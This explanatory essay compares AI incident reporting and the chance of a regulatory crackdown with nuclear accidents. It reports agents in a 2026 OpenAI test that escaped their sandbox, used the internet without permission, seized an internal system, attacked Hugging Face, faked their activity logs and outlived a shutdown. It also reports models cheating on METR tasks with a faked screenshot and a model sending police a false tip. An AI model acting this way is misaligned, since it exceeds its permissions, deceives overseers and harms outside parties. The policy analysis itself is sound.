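The ratings are imperfect. Each country rates its own accidents, and Japan first put Fukushima at level 4, then 5, and did not raise it to 7 until a month after the tsunami. Chernobyl is also rated 7, the highest level, although it released roughly ten times as much radioactive material.

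Even when people know where an accident happened, it can take years to establish who was at fault. The Soviet government held most of the evidence about Chernobyl and shaped the first explanation of the accident. In August 1986 its officials told a meeting in Vienna that the plant's operators were mainly to blame, although Soviet engineers had known about the flawed control rods for three years. In 1992 an advisory group to the IAEA revised its own earlier account and put much more weight on the reactor's design.

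### What AI developers must report

AI has no equivalent of the radiation monitor, which can detect a reactor accident from another country. Outsiders may see the effects of an AI failure, but the records that explain it are usually on the developer's computers. Reporting laws therefore matter more for AI than for reactors. The table lists the main ones as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | To whom, and how fast | When the duty applies |
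|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring | National authorities, within 15 days; 10 days if someone may have died; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | In practice, from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | Since August 2, 2025 |
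| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same kind of developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | From January 1, 2027 |

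The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes Article 73 as an early warning system that would also make providers accountable. The article formally began to apply in August 2026, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that an amendment in July postponed the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk. Until that chapter applies, it is hard to see who could be required to report. The deadlines in the table come from Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

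The EU defines a serious incident broadly. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the definition includes events that lead even indirectly to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights. Article 55 uses the same term for general-purpose models, but the EU could not fine developers for ignoring that article until August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It is also unclear whether the breach did enough damage to count as a serious incident.

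The American definitions are much narrower. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or steals or changes them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" does actual harm, where the risk is of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage;
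- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York copied these definitions but gave developers less time and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A third state, Illinois, passed a related law in July 2026. It requires independent audits of developers' safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does, according to Dunne (2026). IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents with models they use only internally.

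### Why the largest incident was not reportable

At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the attack could only have qualified as the fourth kind of incident.

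KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law's wording leaves some room for argument, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI, and investigators later found that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The official spoke about two weeks before those findings came out, but the office has since defended its position, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

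State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks an earlier bill of his would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed it too, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

Nuclear and AI reporting rules differ most for near misses. In late June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that agents were probing its internal network, and in early July the agents took control of an internal system. A reactor operator with a comparable failure of its safety systems would have had to tell the regulator within hours. California did not require OpenAI to do the same, because nobody had been hurt. A report would have let someone outside the company know about the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face, though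 it might not have prevented the attack, because California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to halt a test.

If AI developers had to report every near miss, officials would have trouble finding the serious ones. The research group METR, for example, found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California has to make early.

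California's deadline also starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can go months without reporting one and still comply with the law. Even when a company reports promptly, the public may learn little, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. According to the CounselStack copy of the statute, the state will publish only an anonymised summary each year. The first is due on January 1, 2027.

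### Voluntary databases and the missing severity scale

Most public records of AI incidents come from voluntary collections. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group press reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for incidents. In 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm and its severity. The European Commission says it wants its rules to align with this framework.

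The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, in which a system has contributed to harm, from an AI hazard, in which it plausibly could. The hazard category covers near misses, which the American laws mostly leave out. But using the framework is voluntary, and a database built from news reports cannot include failures that companies keep secret. If the count rises, systems may be failing more often, more people may be using them, or journalists may have become more interested.

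Researchers have proposed ways to grade the severity of AI incidents, but none is as widely accepted as the nuclear scale. The Hugging Face breach would rank near the bottom of a scale based on harm alone, but considerably higher on one that also counted failed safeguards, as the nuclear scale does. Without an agreed method, headline writers have had to judge the breach's severity themselves, and The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) asked whether "we" had lost control.

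### Hugging Face, Philadelphia and PHP

Three cases from 2026 show different ways in which the source of an AI incident can be hard to establish.

When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, and it later reconstructed more than 17,000 of their actions. But it did not know which model the agents ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI said anything, just as Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl in 1986 before the Soviet Union disclosed the accident. Sweden, however, could use the wind to trace the radiation to a country. Hugging Face called the FBI, and OpenAI, which had the agents' records, identified the model as one of its own.

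OpenAI announced its responsibility the day after it made the connection, much faster than SB 53 would have required. But it acknowledged breaches of several other services only after further reporting by Reuters, according to Tech Policy Press, an online magazine. The company also limited what outside investigators could examine. They looked at only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had first noticed odd behaviour in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. If a criminal group had run the agents on a stolen model, or one that anyone can download, there might have been no company able or willing to find out what had happened.

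The second case did almost no harm. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip ended up marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect it and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic published the case in October, with others it had found, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

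Nobody was hurt, so none of the American definitions would have covered the tip even if every law in the table had been in force. A similar tip from a model could do more harm, for example by naming an innocent person in a believable message. The police would then be investigating that person because of the message, and might not learn for months that a model had written it unless the developer told them.

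AI caused no accident in the case of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers auditing it with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws, and the project released emergency fixes on October 21. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass attack.

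Website owners in this case acted before any mass harm occurred, without waiting for a regulator. Their precautions were brief, and a successful attack could have exposed a great deal of data, so it would be hard to call them an overreaction just because no attack came. The fixes and restrictions may have helped prevent one. Blame for an attack would have been very hard to assign, because the flaws were in ordinary software, AI had helped defenders find them, and investigators might never have learned whether the attackers had also used AI.

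### Rogue AI, negligence or misuse

People have described the Hugging Face attack in ways that blame different parties. Saying the agents went "rogue" suggests that AI itself is dangerous, while saying OpenAI was negligent places the danger in how one company ran its tests. Until OpenAI came forward, it was also reasonable to suspect that a person had deliberately used AI as a weapon. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had ordered the same attack, people would probably have called it cyber-espionage and expected an indictment or sanctions.

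In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues object to describing AI agents as rogue. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved help the company build its defence. They would begin with what managers knew and did. They count 64 days between the first warning and the end of the incident.

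| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 26 | A team sees agents posting messages to one another and using the internet without permission, but does not shut them down |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5–7 | Agents have taken control of an internal system; OpenAI makes partial repairs and resumes the tests |
| July 10–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
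| July 20 | OpenAI confirms that its models were involved |
| July 23–25 | OpenAI shuts down the research models, then stops training and running them |
| July 29 | Staff find one last copy still running |

This is strong evidence of carelessness. The journalist Eoin Higgins makes the related argument in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) that some agents which got into outside databases, including Australian and American government ones, do not appear to have been prohibited from doing so. If they weren't, "rogue" is the wrong word for those cases.

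It fits the attack on Hugging Face better. OpenAI had tried to keep those agents off the internet, but they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI called their activity entirely unauthorised. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent one. By her account, firing a careless manager would leave most of the danger in place, because the next company's models might behave the same way.

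Part of the disagreement is about what "control" means. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. They are right in the sense that OpenAI could certainly have switched the agents off in May, June or early July. But a company that runs agents also needs them to stay within limits while they work. Nobody has shown that OpenAI or its competitors can reliably ensure that, and the cheating METR observed suggests they can't.

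Toner's argument also excuses OpenAI less than it might seem to. If experts had expected such behaviour for years, OpenAI had more reason to stop when the alerts came.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit on November 16 accusing OpenAI of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). In most countries with nuclear power, the law requires a plant's operator to pay for damage from an accident whether or not it was careless, so this kind of argument is unnecessary. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would move American law on AI in that direction. Until a similar rule passes, lawyers for AI companies will have good reason to stress how unpredictable their models are.

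### How these differences could affect a backlash

Doubt about the cause may delay or weaken a backlash, because people need to know what happened before they can demand a remedy. The evidence for this is thin. State attorneys general and members of Congress wrote to OpenAI only after it had named itself, but just five days had passed since Hugging Face's announcement, so we can't tell whether they would have stayed quiet if the cause had remained unknown for longer. The Philadelphia tip could not cause a backlash for two months because nobody outside Anthropic knew where it had come from, and it was too minor to tell us much about a disaster. Doubt also doesn't always prevent action, as websites restricted access over the PHP flaws even though there may have been no attackers.

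There is better evidence that officials react more harshly when a company hides an incident and is later found out. Cruise lost its permits after giving California an incomplete account of a crash. In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power, whose Fukushima plant later had the accident, admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. There had been no accident at the time, but by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were closed for checks. In Philadelphia, the police objected to the delay over a message that had done no damage. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta demanded more information from OpenAI as the company revealed more incidents.

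However, these are officials' reactions to particular companies, and they don't show that concealment makes the public more afraid. Fear of self-driving cars did not rise after the Cruise affair. A company may also disclose an incident late because it failed to notice it. The public may not distinguish this from concealment, and an AI company that discovers an old incident in its records will look secretive even if it reports it the same day. SB 53 could make this worse, because if a journalist obtains a confidential report that the state has held for months, readers may conclude that both the company and the government were hiding something.

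If people don't know whose AI caused an incident, they might distrust the whole industry. Experiments by Longoni and colleagues make this plausible, because people judged other algorithms less harshly once they knew that different contractors had built them. Someone who hears only that "AI" attacked a hospital doesn't know which developers were uninvolved. California's yearly summaries might have a similar effect on a small scale, since they list serious incidents anonymously and so give readers no reason to trust one developer more than another. But no one has measured how the public reacts to a serious AI incident whose source stays unknown, because there has not yet been a prominent one.

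Identifying who caused an accident is not enough to contain distrust. People knew which reactors had failed at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and who ran them, yet people in other countries turned against their own plants. The public also has to believe that other companies do not share the fault, which would be hard for AI developers to show, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar failures. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another. Each therefore has a reason to want its rivals' incidents found and fixed early, but also to keep quiet about its own.

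## Whether a crackdown on AI would follow, and whether it would be an overreaction

One AI company's mistake could turn the public against all AI companies. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing how they would respond if an AI disaster set off a political revolt. They think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. In October 2026, many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company prepares for such scenarios but doesn't treat them as inevitable.

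If the public revolted against AI, the laws that followed might be harsh and still do more good than harm. It therefore helps to ask whether governments would crack down before asking whether they would be wrong to.

### Forecasts of a crackdown

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicts that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He meant an AI-powered attack on energy systems that brings down the financial system or the power grid for a long time. He thinks world leaders other than President Trump would then take notice, but he doesn't say what they would do.

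A 2025 commentary from CNAS warns that a single disaster in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could build public support for "overly burdensome regulation" and cripple AI as accidents crippled nuclear power. But American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, so the precedent is weaker than CNAS assumes.

In the LessWrong forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, the pseudonymous lc (2022) describes how a crackdown could happen. In the scenario, a large technology company releases an AI agent, and people install it in infrastructure or military equipment. The agents then turn on people and kill many of them. Everyone knows which company sold the product, and politicians compete to condemn it. The company closes its AI research, and Congress creates a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new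 medicines may go on sale. In lc's view, voters don't really expect governments to prevent pandemics, but they think a reactor meltdown should never happen, and they would see an AI disaster the same way as a meltdown.

The crackdown scenario depends on everyone agreeing about what caused the accident. Donald Hobson, replying to lc, imagines a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. Some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blame terrorists or bad security. A year later the evidence points to an AI, but nobody knows which one, and the explosion is no longer news. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, thought the post's title was too confident, because a warning shot could plausibly either speed up AI development or slow it down.

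These forecasts are all opinions. The executives in the Axios report know more than most people about what their models might do, but they have no special insight into how Congress would react. They also have a reason to talk about a revolt, because they want to shape the laws that would follow one.

### Why governments might hold back

The companies' own planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down, but they see obstacles to a crackdown because slowing data-centre construction could badly hurt a fragile economy. Anthropic alone has committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure, according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). In 1979, by contrast, American utilities had more power stations than they needed, so stricter rules for new reactors put much less at risk.

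A country can shut down a technology it depends on. Japan got 30% of its electricity from reactors and still closed every one. It was able to because it could import gas and restart old power stations. A company that has rebuilt its work around AI might have no comparable substitute, and would presumably lobby hard to keep using AI.

Military rivalry also gives governments a reason to limit regulation. One commenter on lc's post points out that public pressure restricted nuclear power stations while governments went on building nuclear weapons. A crackdown on AI might likewise restrict products that the public uses but spare military work, or even companies' unreleased models. Some developers argue that they must keep developing AI in case China gets there first. Hinton told Kennedy he was not convinced by this argument, but the likelihood of a crackdown depends more on whether ministers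 believe it than on whether it is sound.

Governments also cannot recall the models that people have already downloaded. Another of lc's critics adds that the chips and code needed to build new ones are far easier to get than uranium. In reply, lc argues that researchers who move abroad to escape a ban lose their funding, and that such evasion rarely works for anything more complicated than narcotics. Both points seem right. A determined government could stop new versions of the most advanced models, because they require huge data centres that are hard to hide, but it could do little about the copies already on people's computers.

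Sceptics who doubt that a disaster would lead to a crackdown often cite Covid-19. The pandemic killed millions of people and may have started in a laboratory, so one might have expected strict limits on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In December 2023, AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs*, a list of events that campaigners have used to argue for regulating a technology, found some efforts to ban such research but no significant change in policy. In May 2025, however, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for the most dangerous of these experiments. There was therefore a partial response, but it took five years, probably in large part because of the dispute over where the virus came from.

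### When alarm becomes law

Earlier American reactor accidents had killed people but attracted far less attention than Three Mile Island. Besides *The China Syndrome* and the spokesmen's retractions, heavy television coverage set it apart, with the networks giving the accident 40% of their evening news in its first week. The accident also made people take sides on building more reactors, as the share of Americans with no opinion fell from over 20% to under 10%.

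Opponents of nuclear power also had allies, including environmentalists and campaigners against nuclear weapons. In France, where public support for nuclear power was similar, no political party backed the movement, and it failed to stop construction. We can't tell from one accident which of these conditions mattered most. But distrust of technology companies is already common, and people who worry about AI could find allies among parents' groups, trade unions and the industry's own staff.

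Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) think scholars have accepted too readily that crises lead to regulation. Their chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, concludes *Policy Shock*, a book on how the United States, Europe and Japan changed their rules after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. They point out that mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant change in US rules, while Congress set up its 1990 programme against acid rain without a crisis. The book mostly covers crises that did lead to new rules, so we can't use it to estimate how often crises have that effect.

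*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), a set of slides from the same project, lists conditions that separate significant change from cosmetic change. Significant change is more likely if the government already wanted reforms that opponents had blocked, if the crisis has clear victims and villains, and if people can imagine the same thing happening to them. Several crises in a row have more effect than one. The process often takes a decade or more. Balleisen suggests that even the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when an oil rig exploded and polluted the Gulf of Mexico, may have led only to limited or cosmetic change.

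According to Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, governments usually respond by replacing officials, demanding more disclosure, tightening standards, raising penalties, reorganising agencies or paying for research. Wiener does not list outright bans, although a very tight standard can amount to one.

AI would meet several of Balleisen's conditions. Congress could revive the bills that stalled in 2026, and the Hugging Face breach was one of a series of incidents. If a disaster killed many people and investigators traced it to a known company, Congress would probably pass a significant law within a few years, most likely on licensing, inspections and liability. A general halt to AI development is much less likely, because it would conflict with so much investment and military planning. If nobody could agree on the cause, then judging by Covid, the response would probably be weak or late.

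Governments can also crack down on the wrong thing. AI Impacts describes how European opposition to genetically modified food grew after people caught mad cow disease from beef in the 1990s, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. Opposition rose by more than ten percentage points in many countries between 1996 and 1999. Supermarkets removed the products, and national bans led to a de facto moratorium across the European Union. The cloning of Dolly the sheep in Scotland may have added to the alarm, and AI Impacts doesn't establish how much of the opposition either event caused. Similarly, an accident with a military drone, for example, could lead to restrictions on software that has little in common with the drone's.

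### What would be AI's coal?

When Germany closed its reactors, economists could work out which other power stations ran more as a result and how much more pollution people nearby breathed. Nobody can measure the harm from an AI crackdown this way, because no government has closed anything comparable. The harm would also depend on what the government restricted. A halt to training more capable models would leave today's models in use, whereas a ban on AI in hospitals would take away tools that doctors already have.

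CNAS says that a stalled AI industry would delay life-saving applications such as drug discovery, but it doesn't estimate the harm. An estimate would require knowing how many drugs AI would bring forward, by how many years, and how many patients each would save. The harm would also take years to appear because new drugs need years of trials, whereas coal smoke reached babies in the Tennessee Valley within months. Driverless cars have much better safety data, but a rule about frontier models need not affect them.

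A ban could weaken defences against cyberattacks, because attackers would keep the models they had already downloaded, while banks and hospitals that obeyed the law might lose access to better ones. This is the closest parallel to coal plants replacing nuclear power, because the dangerous substitute already exists. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used Chinese-developed models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. She also reports that most cybersecurity professionals think only AI can counter attacks made with freely available models. The danger is plausible, but a few cases don't show how many more attacks would succeed under any particular rule, and Congress could exempt defenders.

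In the discussion of lc's post, Jackson Wagner worries that a crackdown would stop the most advanced projects and that others, less likely to end well, would then appear in secret or in other countries. Companies have a similar fear. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that people in the industry increasingly believe that it may soon need to slow down, but that no company can risk doing so alone.

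Nobody has tested this, because no country has imposed such a limit. There is some evidence against it. When a Chinese scientist created gene-edited babies in 2018, scientists around the world condemned him, and China imprisoned him rather than welcome the lead. It is also unclear who the careful developers are, since OpenAI, one of the leading American companies, ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. And the problem arises mainly when one country acts alone, which is why the employees who petitioned Washington in July wanted an international framework.

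Financial regulation has the longest record of rules written to fit the last accident. Bair and Delfin argue that American rules written after the Great Depression and the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s created blind spots that helped cause the crash of 2008. In *Misdiagnosis*, Barth, Caprio and Levine say that American officials responding to that crash misjudged some of its causes, chose the wrong remedies for some causes they had judged correctly, and carried out some good remedies badly.

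Such a rule does harm by using up money and attention while a different danger grows. AI changes faster than banking, so a law based on one accident could be out of date before it takes effect. For example, the 2026 bills that require approval before release would not by themselves have stopped the Hugging Face breach. Still, the evidence comes from a different industry, and economists disagree about what caused the 2008 crash.

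None of this evidence is nearly as strong as the evidence on German coal. Restricting AI could quite possibly lead to many deaths, but any estimate of the number is currently a guess.

### If the possible harm has no clear limit

The judgment that Germany and Japan overreacted depends on comparing the expected deaths from reactor accidents with the deaths from coal. Officials can make that comparison because the harm from a reactor accident is limited, even in the high projections for Chernobyl, and decades of experience give at least rough odds of another accident.

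For advanced AI, both numbers are missing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects experts' estimates of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says 10% to 25%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton gives 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who offers a number is "really just making a wild guess".

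If there is a real chance of harm on that scale, the nuclear analogy fails in the most important respect, because a minor accident that showed AI systems escaping control would be evidence of something far worse than the accident itself. Strict rules might then be justified even if they led to many deaths and nobody had died in the accident. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that hardly anyone would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

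This objection doesn't apply to every AI disaster. The blackout Hinton describes would be terrible, but he says people could recover from it. They could also recover from most cyberattacks. For accidents like these, officials can weigh costs against benefits much as they can for reactors, though with poorer data.

A good objection to justifying rules by the size of the possible harm is that a large enough harm can justify any rule. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. Nobody can tell one in a million from one in a billion by gut feeling, but whether the rule is worth having depends on which is right. No run of safe years would count against the rule, because its supporters could always say that the chance was small but not zero.

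The reply works well against tiny probabilities made up to win an argument, but less well against the 10% or more that some of the people building the technology believe. Their estimates may be wild guesses, but the lack of a track record doesn't make the risk small, and a disaster that can happen only once will never have a track record. It is more useful to ask how much an accident should change our estimate of the risk, and how much a given rule would reduce that risk.

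### A break-even example with invented numbers

All the figures here are made up. Suppose a government is considering a two-year halt to training more capable models. The halt would delay new medicines and other benefits, and 20,000 people would die as a result. Experts think there is a 1% chance that the leading models share a hidden fault that makes them evade human control. If they have the fault, the chance of a disaster in the next two years is 1%, and a halt would give researchers time to halve that chance. If they don't have it, there will be no disaster.

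Then a minor accident happens, of a kind that occurs in 50% of years if the models have the fault and in 5% of years if they don't. Before the accident, the chance of both the fault and such an accident was 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, and the chance of such an accident without the fault was 0.99 × 0.05, or 4.95%. The accident therefore raises the chance that the models have the fault from 1% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.95), or about 9%.

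The expected number of lives saved by the halt is the chance of the fault, times 1%, times one half, times the number of people the disaster would kill.

| Deaths in the disaster | Expected lives saved, judged before the accident | Judged after it | Worth 20,000 lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 46 | No |
| 100 million | 5,000 | 46,000 | Only after the accident |
| 8 billion | 400,000 | 3.7 million | Yes, even before it |

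If the disaster would kill 100 million people, the halt is justified if the chance of the fault is above 4%. The minor accident raises that chance from 1% to 9%, so ordering the halt in response would be sensible. If the disaster would kill only 100,000, the same halt would be a gross overreaction, however frightened people were.

If 8 billion people would die, the halt is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 0.05%. Even a slight suspicion of a fault is then enough to justify it, so the accident hardly affects the decision. Critics of unbounded fears object to this kind of reasoning.

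The government could instead choose a milder option, requiring companies to isolate their tests and admit inspectors, which would cut the chance of a disaster by 40% but lead to 500 deaths. After the accident, with 100 million lives at stake, this option saves about 36,000 lives on balance and the halt saves about 26,000. The halt would then be an overreaction on Meyer's test, since a remedy that led to far fewer deaths was available. With 8 billion lives at stake, however, the halt saves about 700,000 more lives on balance than the milder option, because its slightly greater effect on the risk outweighs the deaths it leads to.

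But the halt might drive research to careless developers and raise the chance of a disaster by a quarter. In the 100 million case, after the accident, it would then cause about 23,000 expected deaths on top of the 20,000 from lost benefits. In the 8 billion case it would cause about 1.8 million. As the possible disaster gets larger, the lost medicines matter less than whether the rule makes a disaster less likely. For people who fear extinction, the move to less careful developers is therefore the most worrying substitute, and nobody has measured it.

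### Writing the rules before the accident

One of several proposals aimed at stopping governments from doing too little or too much after a disaster is to draft the law in advance. In The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), a university student calls for legislation that Congress could pass as soon as it is politically possible, and for legal authority to shut down a dangerous system the moment a crisis begins.

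Drafting early gives people time to think, but governments tend to use whatever plan is available, whether or not it suits the accident. Germany could close its reactors so quickly in 2011 partly because an earlier government had already written a phase-out. Who does the drafting also matters. Curi reports that AI executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but are racing to educate members of Congress so that they can influence what passes after a catastrophe. Others can prepare too, as RAND has done by running "Day After" exercises about advanced AI, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe in *Infinite Potential*.

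An emergency shutdown requires technical means as well as legal authority. Companies are building "kill switches" to stop a dangerous system, and a bill to require them has support from both parties. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Even a cooperative shutdown can miss a copy for days, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A kill switch also wouldn't stop models that other people had downloaded.

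Another idea is to separate emergency measures from permanent ones. Congress held long hearings into the stock market crash of 1929 before it created the Securities and Exchange Commission and passed six major securities laws between 1933 and 1940. An AI law could let officials suspend a system for a few months during an investigation and leave lasting rules until later. The weakness is that interest may have faded by then, and companies would know they could wait.

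An expiry date can keep a rule from outliving its reasons. Lawmakers have to vote again once they know more, or the rule lapses. Balleisen's slides stress the need to review and update rules made after a crisis. But lawmakers can renew a bad rule. Congress set parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after September 11, to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. A good AI rule might also expire just as models became dangerous enough to justify it. It may be better to tie the end of a restriction to evidence, as California did with its freeway ban on Waymo. That requires a convincing test, which is much harder to design for a general-purpose model than for a car.

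Letting restrictions expire wouldn't undo all the damage either. A suspended model can be back in use within hours, but a dispersed research team may be as hard to rebuild as a nuclear workforce.

*Policy Shock* recommends standing agencies of experts to investigate crises and propose changes. Balleisen mentions the American National Transportation Safety Board and the Dutch Safety Board as models, and says that such an agency needs independence, investigative powers, money, and a way to check whether anyone follows its advice. It would help most in determining whether an accident revealed a fault that other systems share, which the break-even example depended on. CNAS proposes a central federal system for reporting AI incidents, which would give investigators a starting point.

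Politicians may act before an inquiry explains the accident. R Street (2018), a Washington think tank, quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who served on the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, as saying that the bill that became the main reform law was already moving before the inquiry began. A permanent agency could start sooner than a new commission, but the National Transportation Safety Board still took 20 months to report on the death of Elaine Herzberg, which involved one car and one company. An AI agency would have to hire people whom the companies could pay far more. It would also need the legal right to take a developer's records, because OpenAI restricted what outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach could examine.
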